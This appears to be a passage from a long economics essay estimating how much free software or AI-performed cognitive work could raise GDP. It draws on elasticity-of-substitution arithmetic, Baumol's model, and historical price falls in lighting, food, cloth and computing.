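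The two percent figure also leaves out software that companies write for themselves. If a bank employs a thousand programmers, their work isn't counted in the software industry's sales, yet AI that writes code for free would save the bank their salaries. National accountants treat such programs as investment and value them at what they cost to make. Business investment in computer equipment and software together peaks at about 4 percent of GDP, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*. Some of that pays for machines, which would not become free, so counting in-house programs would at most roughly double the two percent.

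Most software goes into making other things, and nearly every car, loan and hospital visit now depends on it. That is a stronger argument for a large share, but the price of a car already includes what the carmaker paid for software. If code accounts for $1,000 of the cost of a $40,000 car, free code saves $1,000, even if the car would be useless without it. Counting the whole value of everything that uses software would treat the loss from having no software as if it were the benefit of having more.

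There are two better ways to measure software's role in production. One is its Domar weight, which counts sales to other producers. If the software industry had value added of 2 percent of GDP and bought the same proportion of inputs from other firms as the company in the example, its sales would be about 2.9 percent of GDP. Value added is the right share if AI does the software companies' own work but they still pay for cloud computing. Sales are closer to the right share if finished software appears without the cloud computing and supplies used to make it. Software companies also sell to one another, and those sales should not count twice. The other way is to use what producers pay for information technology. Jones and Tonetti put this at 3.0 percent of value added in private business, and *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) puts it at about 2 percent of GDP. None of these adjustments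 raises the share much above 4 percent.

All of these shares cover what software does now. If software were free and much more capable, firms would also use it for work that people do now, such as handling insurance claims or checking contracts. The relevant share would then include the cost of that work, which the accounts record as wages rather than software spending.

The infinite-software calculation assumes that software takes on no new tasks, and Jones and Tonetti's history of automation suggests that this assumption could matter a great deal. They estimate that at least 87 percent of TFP growth in American private business from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if machines had improved as fast as they did, but producers had used them only for the tasks that machines already performed in 1950. Most of the benefit of better machines therefore came from using them for new tasks.

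The 87 percent is a rough figure. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. The loss would be 57 percent if σ were 0.1 instead of 0.3. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the estimated advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the result would largely disappear. Still, computers would probably have made little difference to the economy if they had done only what punched-card machines did in 1950.

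The widest share covers all cognitive work. *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) defines software this broadly, including human thinking as well as computer programs, and treats it as a complement to hardware, which includes physical labor, machines and computing power. Jones and Tonetti define cognitive work as anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Labor earns about two thirds of US GDP, and they assume half of this goes to cognitive tasks, so s is one third.

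The case for using this share is that an AI able to write any program would probably be able to do much of the other work people do on computers. Free software does not by itself imply that AI has this broader ability. Jones notes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. If that remains true, some cognitive work stays scarce, and the right share is between 2 and 33 percent.

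### Nineteen percent or fifty

Published accounts of Jones's result for cognitive work disagree. Conversable Economist reports that replacing all of it would raise GDP by 19 percent. *The Compounding Fail*, a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, gives a gain of roughly 50 percent over a decade.

Both figures follow from the formula with other inputs fixed and a share of one third. At σ = 0.3, output rises by a factor of 1.5^0.43, or 1.19. At σ = 0.5, it rises by a factor of exactly 1.5. The disagreement is therefore probably about the elasticity and not about how much work AI would do. Since Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value, 19 percent is the figure that fits the rest of their work. (Their draft of March 2026 has 18 percent, which seems to be a slip in rounding.)

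Conversable Economist describes cognitive work as 50 percent of the economy's inputs, which doesn't fit this example. With a share of one half, the gain would be 35 percent at σ = 0.3 and 100 percent at σ = 0.5. The confusion probably arose because cognitive work is half of labor income here but a third of GDP.

The next table lists the different shares and the percentage gain in output when each thing becomes free, first with other inputs fixed and then with the freed inputs moving to other tasks.

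| What becomes free | Share used | σ = 0.3, fixed | σ = 0.3, moving | σ = 0.5, fixed | σ = 0.5, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software industry's output | 2 percent | 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| The use of information technology | 3 percent | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Business investment in computers and software | 4 percent | 1.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| All cognitive work | 33 percent | 19 | 78 | 50 | 125 |

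For software in any ordinary sense, the gain is below 10 percent in every column. For cognitive work it ranges from 19 to 125 percent, so the assumptions about σ and displaced workers matter much more. The higher figures also depend on lawyers, accountants and programmers finding useful work in tasks AI cannot do.

Even 125 percent may seem modest for infinite productivity in a third of the economy. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links. Under the formula, if AI did 95 percent of all work for free and the other inputs stayed fixed, output would be only 3.6 times as large at σ = 0.3 and 20 times as large at σ = 0.5. Most of the benefit comes from automating the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti give helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night as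 one example of work that people may go on doing for decades.

### Why estimates for AI as a whole differ tenfold

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem to estimate the effect of AI over ten years in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His formula multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI takes on by the average saving in cost:

gain in TFP = share of tasks affected × cost saving on those tasks

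Jones's free software example has the same structure, with a share of 2 percent and a saving of 100 percent. Acemoglu uses a larger share but a much smaller saving. He assumes that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to use it for 23 percent of these within ten years, so the share is 4.6 percent of the economy. AI saves 27 percent of labor costs on those tasks, and labor accounts for about 57 percent of the cost of the work, so the total saving is about 15 percent. Multiplying the share by the saving gives a gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points of TFP growth a year.

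Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year in *AI and Growth*. They kept Acemoglu's formula but questioned his numbers. Their central estimate is about 0.7 points a year, ten times his, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24.

The largest sources of the gap are the share of tasks AI can help with and the share of those tasks that firms will find worth automating. If AI could help with 60 percent of tasks instead of 20, the estimated gain would triple. If firms also used it for 80 percent of those tasks instead of 23, the gain would rise by a further factor of about 3.5, to 0.74 percentage points a year, with no change to Acemoglu's assumptions about cost savings.

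Aghion and Bunel have a good argument for raising the second input. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study of how many jobs would be profitable to automate with computer vision at the costs of the time. Computing has been getting cheaper for decades, so tasks that were too expensive to automate in 2024 may be worth automating well before 2034. The case for 60 percent is less clear, because studies of which tasks AI can help with define "help" differently.

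A later estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, shows how directly the result depends on the inputs. The group assumes that AI affects roughly 10 percent of GDP in the short run and saves 25 percent of labor costs, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026). Acemoglu's formula, with his figure of 57 percent for labor's share of the cost, gives 0.14 points a year from those inputs. Cunningham's (2025) compilation of forecasts of AI's effect on growth lists Penn Wharton's own result as 0.15.

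Hulten's theorem fails for large changes, but that explains almost none of these differences. For a 15 percent saving on 4.6 percent of the economy, raising σ from zero to one increases the ten-year gain only from 0.71 to 0.77 percent. Acemoglu and his critics disagree about how much work AI will do and how soon.

Both estimates date from 2024 and rest on older evidence. Acemoglu's 27 percent is the average from two experiments with early-2020s chatbots, one on professional writing and the other on customer support. Moll and Imas, who are skeptical of double-digit growth, think the explosion in AI capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. If they are right, someone repeating the exercise today would probably find more tasks that AI can do and larger savings on each.

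The simple multiplication would become unreliable if the savings were large enough. If AI did all cognitive work for free, the formula would give a gain of one third times 100 percent, or 33 percent. Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity instead implies a gain of 19 percent if other inputs stay fixed, or 78 percent if the displaced workers find other work.

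## When a price falls, does the sector's share of spending shrink or grow?

When a good gets cheaper, people pay less for each unit but buy more units. Whether its share of spending shrinks or grows depends on the elasticity of substitution. If its price halves relative to other goods, relative spending on it falls by 29 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, stays the same at 1, and doubles at 2.

Suppose a sector starts with a share s of spending, and its price relative to everything else is multiplied by p. At an elasticity σ, its share becomes

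new share = s × p^(1−σ) / (s × p^(1−σ) + 1 − s)

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies an equivalent formula to tasks. A fall in price shrinks the share of spending when σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below one, because the exponent 1 − σ is then positive. The share grows if σ is above one, which makes the exponent negative.

If the price falls because the sector has become more productive, and labor and capital move freely, real GDP is multiplied by

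(s × p^(1−σ) + 1 − s)^(1/(σ−1))

or by p^(−s) when σ is exactly one. For example, suppose software starts with 2 percent of spending and becomes 99 percent cheaper, so that s is 0.02 and p is 0.01.

| Elasticity | Software's new share (percent) | Software multiplied by | Everything else multiplied by | Rise in GDP (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.02 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 1.00 | 9.6 |
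| 2 | 67 | 3,356 | 0.34 | 198 |

The technology is the same in every row, but its effect on GDP ranges from barely noticeable to transformative. The gap widens if the price falls by another 99 percent. GDP rises a further 0.4 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and 9.6 percent at an elasticity of 1, but at an elasticity of 2 it grows to 67 times its level after the first price fall.

The last row also shows why a high elasticity is hard to believe over such a large price change. Two thirds of all labor and capital would move into software, and people would choose to live with a third as much of everything else, including food and housing. The elasticity might be 2 for the first halving of the price and fall well below 2 later.

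### Baumol's model

In 1967 the American economist William Baumol modeled an economy whose sectors improve at different speeds. Labor is the only input. Productivity grows steadily in a progressive sector, such as manufacturing, and not at all in a stagnant one, such as live music, where a half-hour quintet still takes five musicians half an hour to play. But orchestras have to pay musicians enough to keep them from taking factory jobs, so musicians' wages rise with factory productivity, and concerts become increasingly expensive relative to manufactured goods.

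Baumol assumed that people consume factory goods and music in fixed proportions, so the elasticity of substitution between them is zero. Suppose each sector starts with half the workers and factory productivity grows 4 percent a year. Total output grows 2 percent a year at first, but growth slows to 0.5 percent after 50 years, when 88 percent of workers are musicians. After a century, factory workers are 50 times as productive, but they make up only 2 percent of the workforce and growth is below 0.1 percent. Total output never reaches twice its starting level, however long factory productivity keeps growing.

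A higher elasticity weakens the drag and can reverse it. After 50 years of the same productivity growth, the economy would be growing 1.1 percent a year if the elasticity were 0.5, and 3.5 percent if it were 2. In the second case, which Nordhaus (2017) calls "Baumol's cost euphoria" in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, spending moves toward the fast-improving sector and total growth speeds up. Even then, consumption can't grow faster than productivity in that sector, so shifts in consumer demand alone can't make growth accelerate without limit.

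### What Americans spent as prices fell

In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), the Yale economist William Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions on US industries from 1948 to 2001. Stagnant industries clearly had rising relative prices and falling relative output. The fall in output contradicts Baumol's fixed proportions, since people did switch toward what became cheaper, though probably not enough to raise the cheaper products' share of spending. Stagnant industries tended to gain share in nominal output, as an elasticity below one implies, but this result was only marginally statistically significant. Nordhaus also found that the shift toward stagnant sectors had reduced overall productivity growth.

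In his later paper on an economic singularity, Nordhaus looked at 89 categories of consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which again points to an elasticity below one. This slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, which over 50 years would leave consumption about 5 percent lower than otherwise. The Baumol effect has been real in the United States, but far weaker than in Baumol's own example.

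Information technology was an exception to the pattern. Nordhaus grouped six categories, including telephones, internet services and information equipment, and found that their combined share of spending rose in every period he examined, even though their prices fell steadily. That could mean an elasticity above one, but he found no consistent evidence of this when he compared the six with one another. The share may also have risen because people were getting richer or because companies kept inventing new products.

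By contrast, Jones and Tonetti find that the share of income paid to information technology in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent even as computing power grew rapidly. They take this as evidence that the elasticity is below one, and use 0.3.

The fall in the share looks too small for an elasticity that low. Suppose computing became 99 percent cheaper relative to other things after 2000. If firms had used it only for the same tasks as before, an elasticity of 0.3 would have cut its share from 4.3 percent to about 0.2 percent. Under the same assumption, the actual fall to 3.0 percent implies an elasticity of about 0.9. The figures are compatible with 0.3 only if firms gave computers many new tasks, which Jones and Tonetti's history of automation suggests they did.

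In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones explain that automating more tasks raises the automated sector's share of GDP, while the falling price of what it already makes reduces that share. In their model, at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extending automation from 50 to 60 percent of tasks multiplies the ratio of spending on automated tasks to spending on other tasks by 2.25. If capital per worker also grows by a factor of 2.25, falling prices cancel that increase exactly. The automated share can therefore stay near a third even as machines take over almost every task, because newly automated work makes up for the share that farming and manufacturing lose.

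### Nordhaus's test for a singularity

Computer scientists use "singularity" to mean a point at which machines improve so fast that people no longer matter to the economy. Nordhaus defines it by growth of more than 20 percent a year. The figures below come from a draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which was published four years later as Nordhaus (2021).

Nordhaus focuses mainly on production rather than consumption. If firms can readily substitute information capital, such as computers and software, for other inputs, its share of all inputs should rise toward 100 percent. Growth would then accelerate, because an economy can use information capital to produce more information capital.

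Information capital's share of the total capital stock was rising, mostly because of software and other intellectual property, although the share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen. At its growth rate from 1960 to 2012, information capital's share would take more than a century to pass 80 percent, roughly the level at which growth took off in Nordhaus's simulation. Capital's share of national income had also risen by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that rate would reach 80 percent around 2100. Nordhaus's four other tests, including one for faster productivity growth, were negative or ambiguous, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

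That was a reasonable reading of data that ended before the current generation of AI, but extrapolating a share is a poor way to predict when a takeoff will happen. Nordhaus's simulation uses an elasticity of 1.25. At that value, a sector that starts with 2 percent of spending has 6 percent after its price falls by 99 percent, 17 percent after a second such fall and 39 percent after a third. The early increases are small in percentage points even when the share is heading toward 100 percent. A share that shrank as prices fell would be better evidence against a takeoff, unless the technology was also losing tasks for some other reason.

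### When people have had enough

The share formula assumes homothetic preferences, so it leaves out the effect of rising income on the share. Suppose a household spends 2 percent of its budget on software, and its income doubles while prices stay the same. Under the formula, it spends twice as much on software, and the share stays at 2 percent. If it already has all the software it wants, its software spending stays the same and the share falls to 1 percent. If software is a luxury and the household spends three times as much on it, the share rises to 3 percent.

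Satiation is the extreme case, in which people don't want more of a good however low its price falls. A household needs one tax return a year and wouldn't want more if they were free. If people wanted no more software than they already had, a 99 percent price fall would cut software's share of spending from 2 percent to 0.02 percent.

Keynes predicted in 1930 that technology would eventually satisfy people's economic needs in general and leave them wondering what to do with their leisure. Almost a century later, Nordhaus sees no sign of this. When people have enough of one thing, they spend their money on something else.

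The effects of income and price are hard to separate in real data because technology tends to lower prices and raise incomes at the same time. Nordhaus's test of consumer spending is valid only if the goods that got cheaper were not also unusually attractive to richer people. If information technology is a luxury, its share could rise even with an elasticity below one. If people mostly want it for a few fixed purposes, its share could later fall even though demand once responded strongly to price.

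### Where the money goes instead

When a good becomes cheaper, people can spend the money they save on things that are hard to make more of, such as land in good locations. But they have money left over only if they don't spend it all on buying more of the cheaper good. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models people dividing their resources among an automated good, a good in fixed supply and everything else. In this model, rent on the fixed good rises only if total spending on the automated good falls.

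Suppose people use 40 of their 100 units of resources to get the automated good, and automation cuts this to 10. The amount left for other uses rises from 60 to 90, and rent on the fixed good rises by half. But if people respond to the lower price by using 60 units on the automated good, only 40 are left, and the rent falls by a third. Song's exact result depends on people always dividing what is left in the same proportions, but the basic accounting is sound, because money people spend on more software isn't available for seaside houses.

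When spending does move to goods in fixed supply, it raises their prices more than it raises output. If everyone bids more for the same seaside houses, higher rents raise nominal GDP but not real GDP, because the number of houses hasn't changed. The owners get richer at the expense of the tenants. As these goods take a larger share of spending, everything that is still improving also counts for less in GDP growth, as happens with concerts in Baumol's model.

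Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put natural resources' share of output below 5 percent and say it is not appreciably rising. If resources turned out to be complements to machines, their share would rise toward 100 percent as machines multiplied, and resource scarcity would eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek do not expect a hard limit soon, partly because human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth in sunlight.

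Some of the money could also go to computer chips, but even a fixed stock of chips need not stay valuable. Song shows that the chips' rent falls toward zero if people want only so much computing and better technology lets the same chips deliver it with ever fewer other resources. The chips keep earning rent if computing capacity still limits how much of the automated good people can have.

Human work may be a more important destination for the spending that falling prices free up. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages in other occupations, such as construction, are 34 percent higher than they would be without AI, while wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower. Labor's overall share of income still falls from 60 to 45 percent, with the difference going to capital.

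These gains for physical workers depend on robots not catching up, and the scenario leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Even if machines could do everything, some people would probably still pay for a human to do some jobs. Trammell and Korinek point out that total spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero, even though cars and motorboats have replaced them for most purposes. They cite Korinek's conjecture that demand for human workers may survive in childcare, sports, the arts and religious services. They also say that economic theory can't be used to predict the relative price of such services, and so can't be used to predict their share of spending.

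### How well economists know the elasticity

Published estimates disagree on whether the elasticity across tasks is above or below one. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, but they note that other estimates are above one. Jones and Tonetti infer their 0.3 mainly from research on capital and labor. Nordhaus read the evidence on capital and labor differently and found an elasticity that could not be reliably distinguished from one. Between information capital and other inputs, his evidence pointed to an elasticity above one, though perhaps below one for equipment since 2000.

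Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a task. Two ways of checking a contract are close substitutes, but checking contracts and pouring concrete are not. Researchers who compare broad groups of work will therefore tend to find lower elasticities than those who compare narrow ones. AI could affect most kinds of work, so the broad comparisons seem more relevant. That is a reason to prefer elasticities below one, but only a weak reason to choose 0.3 over 0.8.

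If all cognitive work, which makes up a third of the economy, became 99 percent cheaper and the displaced workers found equally productive jobs elsewhere, GDP would be 2.0 times as large with an elasticity of 0.5, 4.6 times with an elasticity of 1, and 8.8 times with an elasticity of 1.25. Published estimates of the elasticity cover that whole range.

### Why old estimates may not hold for AI

Even a precise estimate from past decades might be wrong for AI, because the elasticity between AI and labor depends partly on what AI costs and how widely firms can use it. In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) model firms that pay a fixed cost for each task they automate, such as for training or fine-tuning a system, so AI has a greater advantage in tasks that a firm performs more often.

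Suppose it costs $1 million to train a system to inspect products and almost nothing to run it, while a human inspection costs $1. Suppose also that a factory must recover the training cost within a year. A factory that does 900,000 inspections a year will keep its human inspectors at first, but will replace them all if the training cost falls by 20 percent. A factory that does 100,000 will keep its inspectors until the cost has fallen by 90 percent. Someone who measured the elasticity in small factories after the 20 percent cut would conclude that people and AI are hardly substitutes. A general-purpose model that many firms can use without retraining could quickly make AI worthwhile for small factories.

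Trammell and Korinek describe a more radical change. In one of their models, robots can do everything workers do, but at first they cost more to build than they are worth. All capital is therefore ordinary equipment, whose elasticity of substitution with labor is one. As the economy accumulates equipment, wages rise until building robots becomes profitable. Capital and labor are then perfect substitutes at the margin, even if the robots have not improved, and earlier data would contain no sign of the change.

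Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues on similar grounds that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. On this view, growth then depends on how fast automation proceeds and when general-purpose robots arrive. The argument is right about human labor. If machines can do every task and build more machines, slow-improving human workers no longer hold back output, however low the elasticity across tasks. But the elasticity between what machines make and what they can't make more of, such as land, would still matter, because it would determine the share of spending that goes to land.

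## What happened to light, food, cloth and computing

As a good gets cheaper, its share of spending may grow for decades and then shrink. Between 1800 and 1850, the price of artificial light in Britain fell by about two thirds, and the share of income spent on it more than quadrupled. By 2000 the price had fallen another thousandfold, and the share had dropped by more than nine tenths. American cotton and steel rose and fell in a similar way, and computing may be doing so now. Farming's share mostly just shrank, because people wanted only so much more food.

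### Light

Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, reconstructed the price and use of light in Britain from three centuries of records on candles, gas, kerosene and electricity. They measured the light from each fuel in lumen-hours. A wax candle gives off about 13 lumens and an old 60-watt bulb about 700. Prices in the table are in year-2000 pounds, and the last column is price times use, divided by income per person.

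| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours per person | Share of income (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | 0.5 |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | 2.3 |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | 2.0 |
| 1950 | £18 | 3,100,000 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13,000,000 | 0.2 |

In 1800 the average person had the equivalent of one wax candle for about 14 minutes a night. By 2000 that had risen to two 60-watt bulbs burning day and night, counting the lights in shops, offices and streets.

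Richer households spent more than these averages suggest. econlife's *The Light Side of Economic Growth* (2018) puts lighting at about 4 percent of income for a typical middle-class urban household in 1800, and under 1 percent in the 1990s. Most people in 1800 could not afford to light their homes that way. Gas reached the middle classes from the 1840s and kerosene reached poorer households from the 1860s, which helps explain why spending on light grew so much while its price fell.

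Fouquet and Pearson also estimated the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls 1 percent. For a good with a small share of spending, this is nearly the same as the elasticity of substitution. The price elasticity was about 1.2 in the early nineteenth century, peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s, and fell below one around 1900. They warn that these estimates may be artifacts of their method, but the broad pattern doesn't depend on them. Light per person grew about 230-fold in the nineteenth century, but would have grown less than 60-fold if use had risen in proportion to income and to the fall in price. In the twentieth century it grew about 50-fold, compared with about 500-fold under the same assumption.

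The table also shows how little light could add to real growth. Weighting the growth of light by its average share of income in each half-century gives a contribution of about 0.07 percentage points a year in 1800–50, 0.13 in 1850–1900, 0.08 in 1900–50 and 0.02 in 1950–2000. Light per person rose nearly 12,000-fold over the two centuries, which made people about 15 percent richer by this measure.

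For most of this period, statisticians didn't know the price of light. William Nordhaus chose lighting to test price indexes because illumination has not changed since antiquity, though the products that provide it have. BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how he burned 9 kilograms of wood in front of a light meter, then did the same with sesame oil in a Roman lamp. From such measurements he calculated how long people in different periods had to work for 1,000 lumen-hours of light. Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* lists his results: 58 hours in the Paleolithic, 5.4 hours in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours, or less than half a second, in 1992.

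That is a 45,000-fold fall since 1800. It is much larger than the 3,200-fold fall in the British table, mainly because it includes wage growth as well as the fall in price. The BBC's 500,000-fold figure is larger still because it starts from firewood.

Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, compared his series with a traditional price index for light. He found that traditional indexes had overstated price growth by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century. Such an index follows the price of candles, then kerosene, then electricity. When households switch from one to the next, it records no fall in price, even if the new source gives far more light for the money. It also misses better bulbs, which give more light from the same electricity.

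An error of 900- to 1,600-fold over nearly two centuries is a little under 4 percent a year. If light takes 1 percent of spending, correcting the error would add less than 0.04 percentage points a year to real growth, which would barely change GDP. Nordhaus worries more that most of what people buy today did not exist in 1800. If goods that make up a third of spending had errors as large as light's, official figures would understate growth by more than 1 percentage point a year, though few goods have improved as much as light.

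Light also helped people produce other things. In *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) point out that Edison's bulb set off a wave of inventions in generating and distributing electricity, and that cheap electricity then made household appliances possible. GDP includes these, but not under lighting. A product's share of spending is a good guide to what making more of it would add, but not to what later inventions based on it will add.

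### Food

In 1900 farming employed about two fifths of American workers. It now employs fewer than 2 percent and produces about 1 percent of GDP.

Farms became steadily more productive. The economist James Bessen cites estimates that output per worker in corn, oats and wheat grew 2.3 to 2.6 percent a year from the mid-nineteenth century to the early twentieth. Jones and Tonetti report that total factor productivity in agriculture grew 3.3 percent a year from 1950 to 2021, compared with 1.2 percent for private business as a whole. At those rates, farms in 2021 got about ten times as much from the same labor and capital as in 1950, while business as a whole got a little over twice as much.

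If competition made farms pass the whole difference on to buyers, the price of farms' contribution to food fell by more than three quarters relative to other prices. Shoppers saw a smaller fall, because the price of bread also covers milling, baking and delivery.

As food became cheaper, people did not eat proportionally more of it. American farm output has roughly tripled since the late 1940s, but the population has more than doubled. As people get richer, they also spend a smaller share of their income on food, a pattern economists call Engel's law. Low prices and high incomes therefore both reduced farming's share of the economy.

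Farming makes up 1 percent of output, so its TFP growth of 3.3 percent a year adds about 0.03 percentage points to the economy's annual TFP growth. If farming still made up 40 percent of output, the same growth would add 1.3 points, more than the TFP growth of the whole private business sector.

This is not a measurement problem, because raw foodstuffs, as Bresnahan and Gordon observe, have hardly changed in a century. Statisticians can compare a pound of steak in 1893, at $0.50, with a pound today, and don't have to price new characteristics as they do for light.

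Farming's decline still made the economy much larger, because the people who left farms went on to make other things. Suppose 40 percent of workers produce food, and better machines eventually make it possible to produce the same amount with almost no workers. The share of workers making everything else rises from 60 percent to nearly 100. If the additional workers are as productive as those already there, output of everything else rises by about two thirds. Over a century, that adds about 0.5 percentage points a year to growth, after which the extra growth stops. A large sector can therefore add a lot to GDP by losing workers, even if people want no more of what it makes.

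### Cloth and steel

In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton mills and steelworks grew about 3 percent a year, only slightly faster than in grain farming. Yet farming's share of jobs fell while textiles and steel took on workers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) attributes the difference to demand.

Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold over the century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so making the cloth Americans used took more than three times as much labor. Demand later grew more slowly than productivity. Between 1810 and 2011, output per hour rose more than 800-fold and the inflation-adjusted price fell roughly a thousandfold, but in the later decades people bought little more cloth as it got cheaper. The weaving industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Steel employment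 fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports account for some of these losses, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

The number of jobs in cloth-making is a good guide to spending on cloth. In Bessen's model, the price of cloth is the wage divided by output per worker, so total spending on cloth equals the total wages of cloth workers. If a price cut raises the quantity sold more than proportionally, spending and total wages both grow.

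Bessen's very rough estimates of the price elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, and from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel. By these estimates, a 10 percent price cut would have raised sales of cotton cloth by more than 20 percent in 1810 and by about 0.2 percent in 1995.

To explain the change, Bessen assumes that people have many possible uses for cloth, some more valuable than others. A first set of clothes is worth a high price, but curtains are worth buying only if cloth is cheap. People buy cloth for every use that is worth more to them than the price. When cloth is expensive, most uses are worth less than the price, so a price cut adds many new ones. Once cloth is very cheap, people already buy it for most uses, so a further cut adds few.

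The exponential is one of the distributions for which Bessen proves this pattern, and its arithmetic is easy. If the price is p times the average value of a use, people buy a fraction e^(−p) of all the cloth they could want, and the price elasticity is p. If tastes stay the same and p falls from 4 to 1, the quantity rises 20-fold and spending rises fivefold. When p falls by another 90 percent, to 0.1, the quantity rises only 2.5-fold and spending drops by three quarters.

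The model is very simple and leaves out new uses that inventors find later. It closely fits the history of cotton, steel and cars, but a flexible curve will fit most industries that grew and then shrank. The model is more useful for showing that an elasticity measured at one price may be badly wrong at another. If people have large unmet needs for software, free code could raise spending on software for years before the share starts to fall. Bessen limited his own AI forecasts to ten or twenty years, partly because markets that seem to have unmet demand now may be saturated by then.

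Statisticians could measure cloth and steel more easily than light, because they could count yards and tons. But much of the cotton boom came before governments compiled GDP, so the only figures for its effect on growth are historians' later estimates.

### Computing

A traditional price index would have mismeasured the price of computers as badly as it did the price of light. If a store sells a computer for $1,000 one year and one twice as fast for $1,000 the next, an index based on the sticker price shows no change.

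American statisticians use hedonic prices instead. They run a regression across many models on sale to estimate how much buyers pay for each characteristic, such as speed or memory. Suppose this year's $1,000 computer is twice as fast as last year's $1,000 computer, and the regression shows that doubling the speed adds 40 percent to the price. A machine as slow as last year's would then cost about $714, so the index records a fall of 29 percent. The method is roughly similar to Nordhaus's, which tracked the price of light itself rather than the price of lamps or fuel.

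Computer prices fell faster after 1995, by nearly 28 percent a year from 1995 to 1998, according to Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000). At that rate, the price of a given amount of computing falls by almost two thirds in three years.

Bresnahan and Gordon doubt that users benefit by as much as this implies. The official index counts increases in speed and memory, but more complex software uses up many of them, and a slightly better word processor is worth far less than the first one. They also point out that a hedonic index works well when a new product is a close substitute for old ones after adjusting for quality, but understates the benefit when the product does something new.

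Information technology's share of income rose during the 1990s and has fallen since, both in Jones and Tonetti's series and in an earlier version that Jones presented. In the earlier version, it rises from about 2.5 to 3.1 percent of GDP and then falls to 2 percent. But *On the Welfare Implications of Automation* (2017) finds that the income share of information and communication technology has risen since the 1950s. Both findings can be true if the share grew for about half a century and then fell, as it did for light and cloth. A quarter of a century of decline is not enough to show that the share will keep falling, especially if AI gives computers new tasks.

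Jones estimates that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but he notes that we are not 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti give 50 million per chip, which makes little difference to the argument.

The small share only partly explains why the effect on growth was so modest. If transistors were the right measure of output, a 100-millionfold increase over 50 years at a constant share of 3 percent would have added about 1.1 percentage points to growth every year, more than half of the growth in American income per person. The actual effect was smaller because much of the 3 percent pays for software and communications equipment, which have improved much more slowly than transistors, and because doubling the number of transistors in a machine does not double its usefulness.

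### Computers in the growth figures of the 1990s

For a few years the effect was large enough to see. Growth accounting divides an economy's growth among its causes. The contribution of each type of capital is its share of income multiplied by its growth rate.

Jorgenson and Stiroh found that computer hardware contributed 0.46 percentage points a year to American growth in the late 1990s, more than five times as much as before. Software and communications equipment added about 0.3 points more. Their method uses computers' current share of income, which avoids the exaggeration that comes from valuing computers at old prices.

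Output per hour grew about 1 percentage point a year faster in the second half of the 1990s than in the first. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) attributed about two thirds of the increase to information technology, because firms gave their workers much more computing equipment and computer makers became more efficient at producing it. They note that earlier work had found only a modest effect from information technology through the early 1990s.

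These studies are strong evidence that a technology with a small share can have a noticeable effect on GDP. Hardware did because its quantity was growing extremely fast while its share was near its peak. The calculation assumes that computers earned their owners about as much as they added to output, so if firms bought equipment they didn't need, the true contribution was smaller.

The acceleration lasted five years, and growth slowed again in the following decades. An extra two thirds of a point a year over that period makes the economy about 3.4 percent larger. If the gains remained, this was a level effect, though someone looking at the data in 2000 could easily have mistaken it for a growth effect.

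### Two percent a year since 1870

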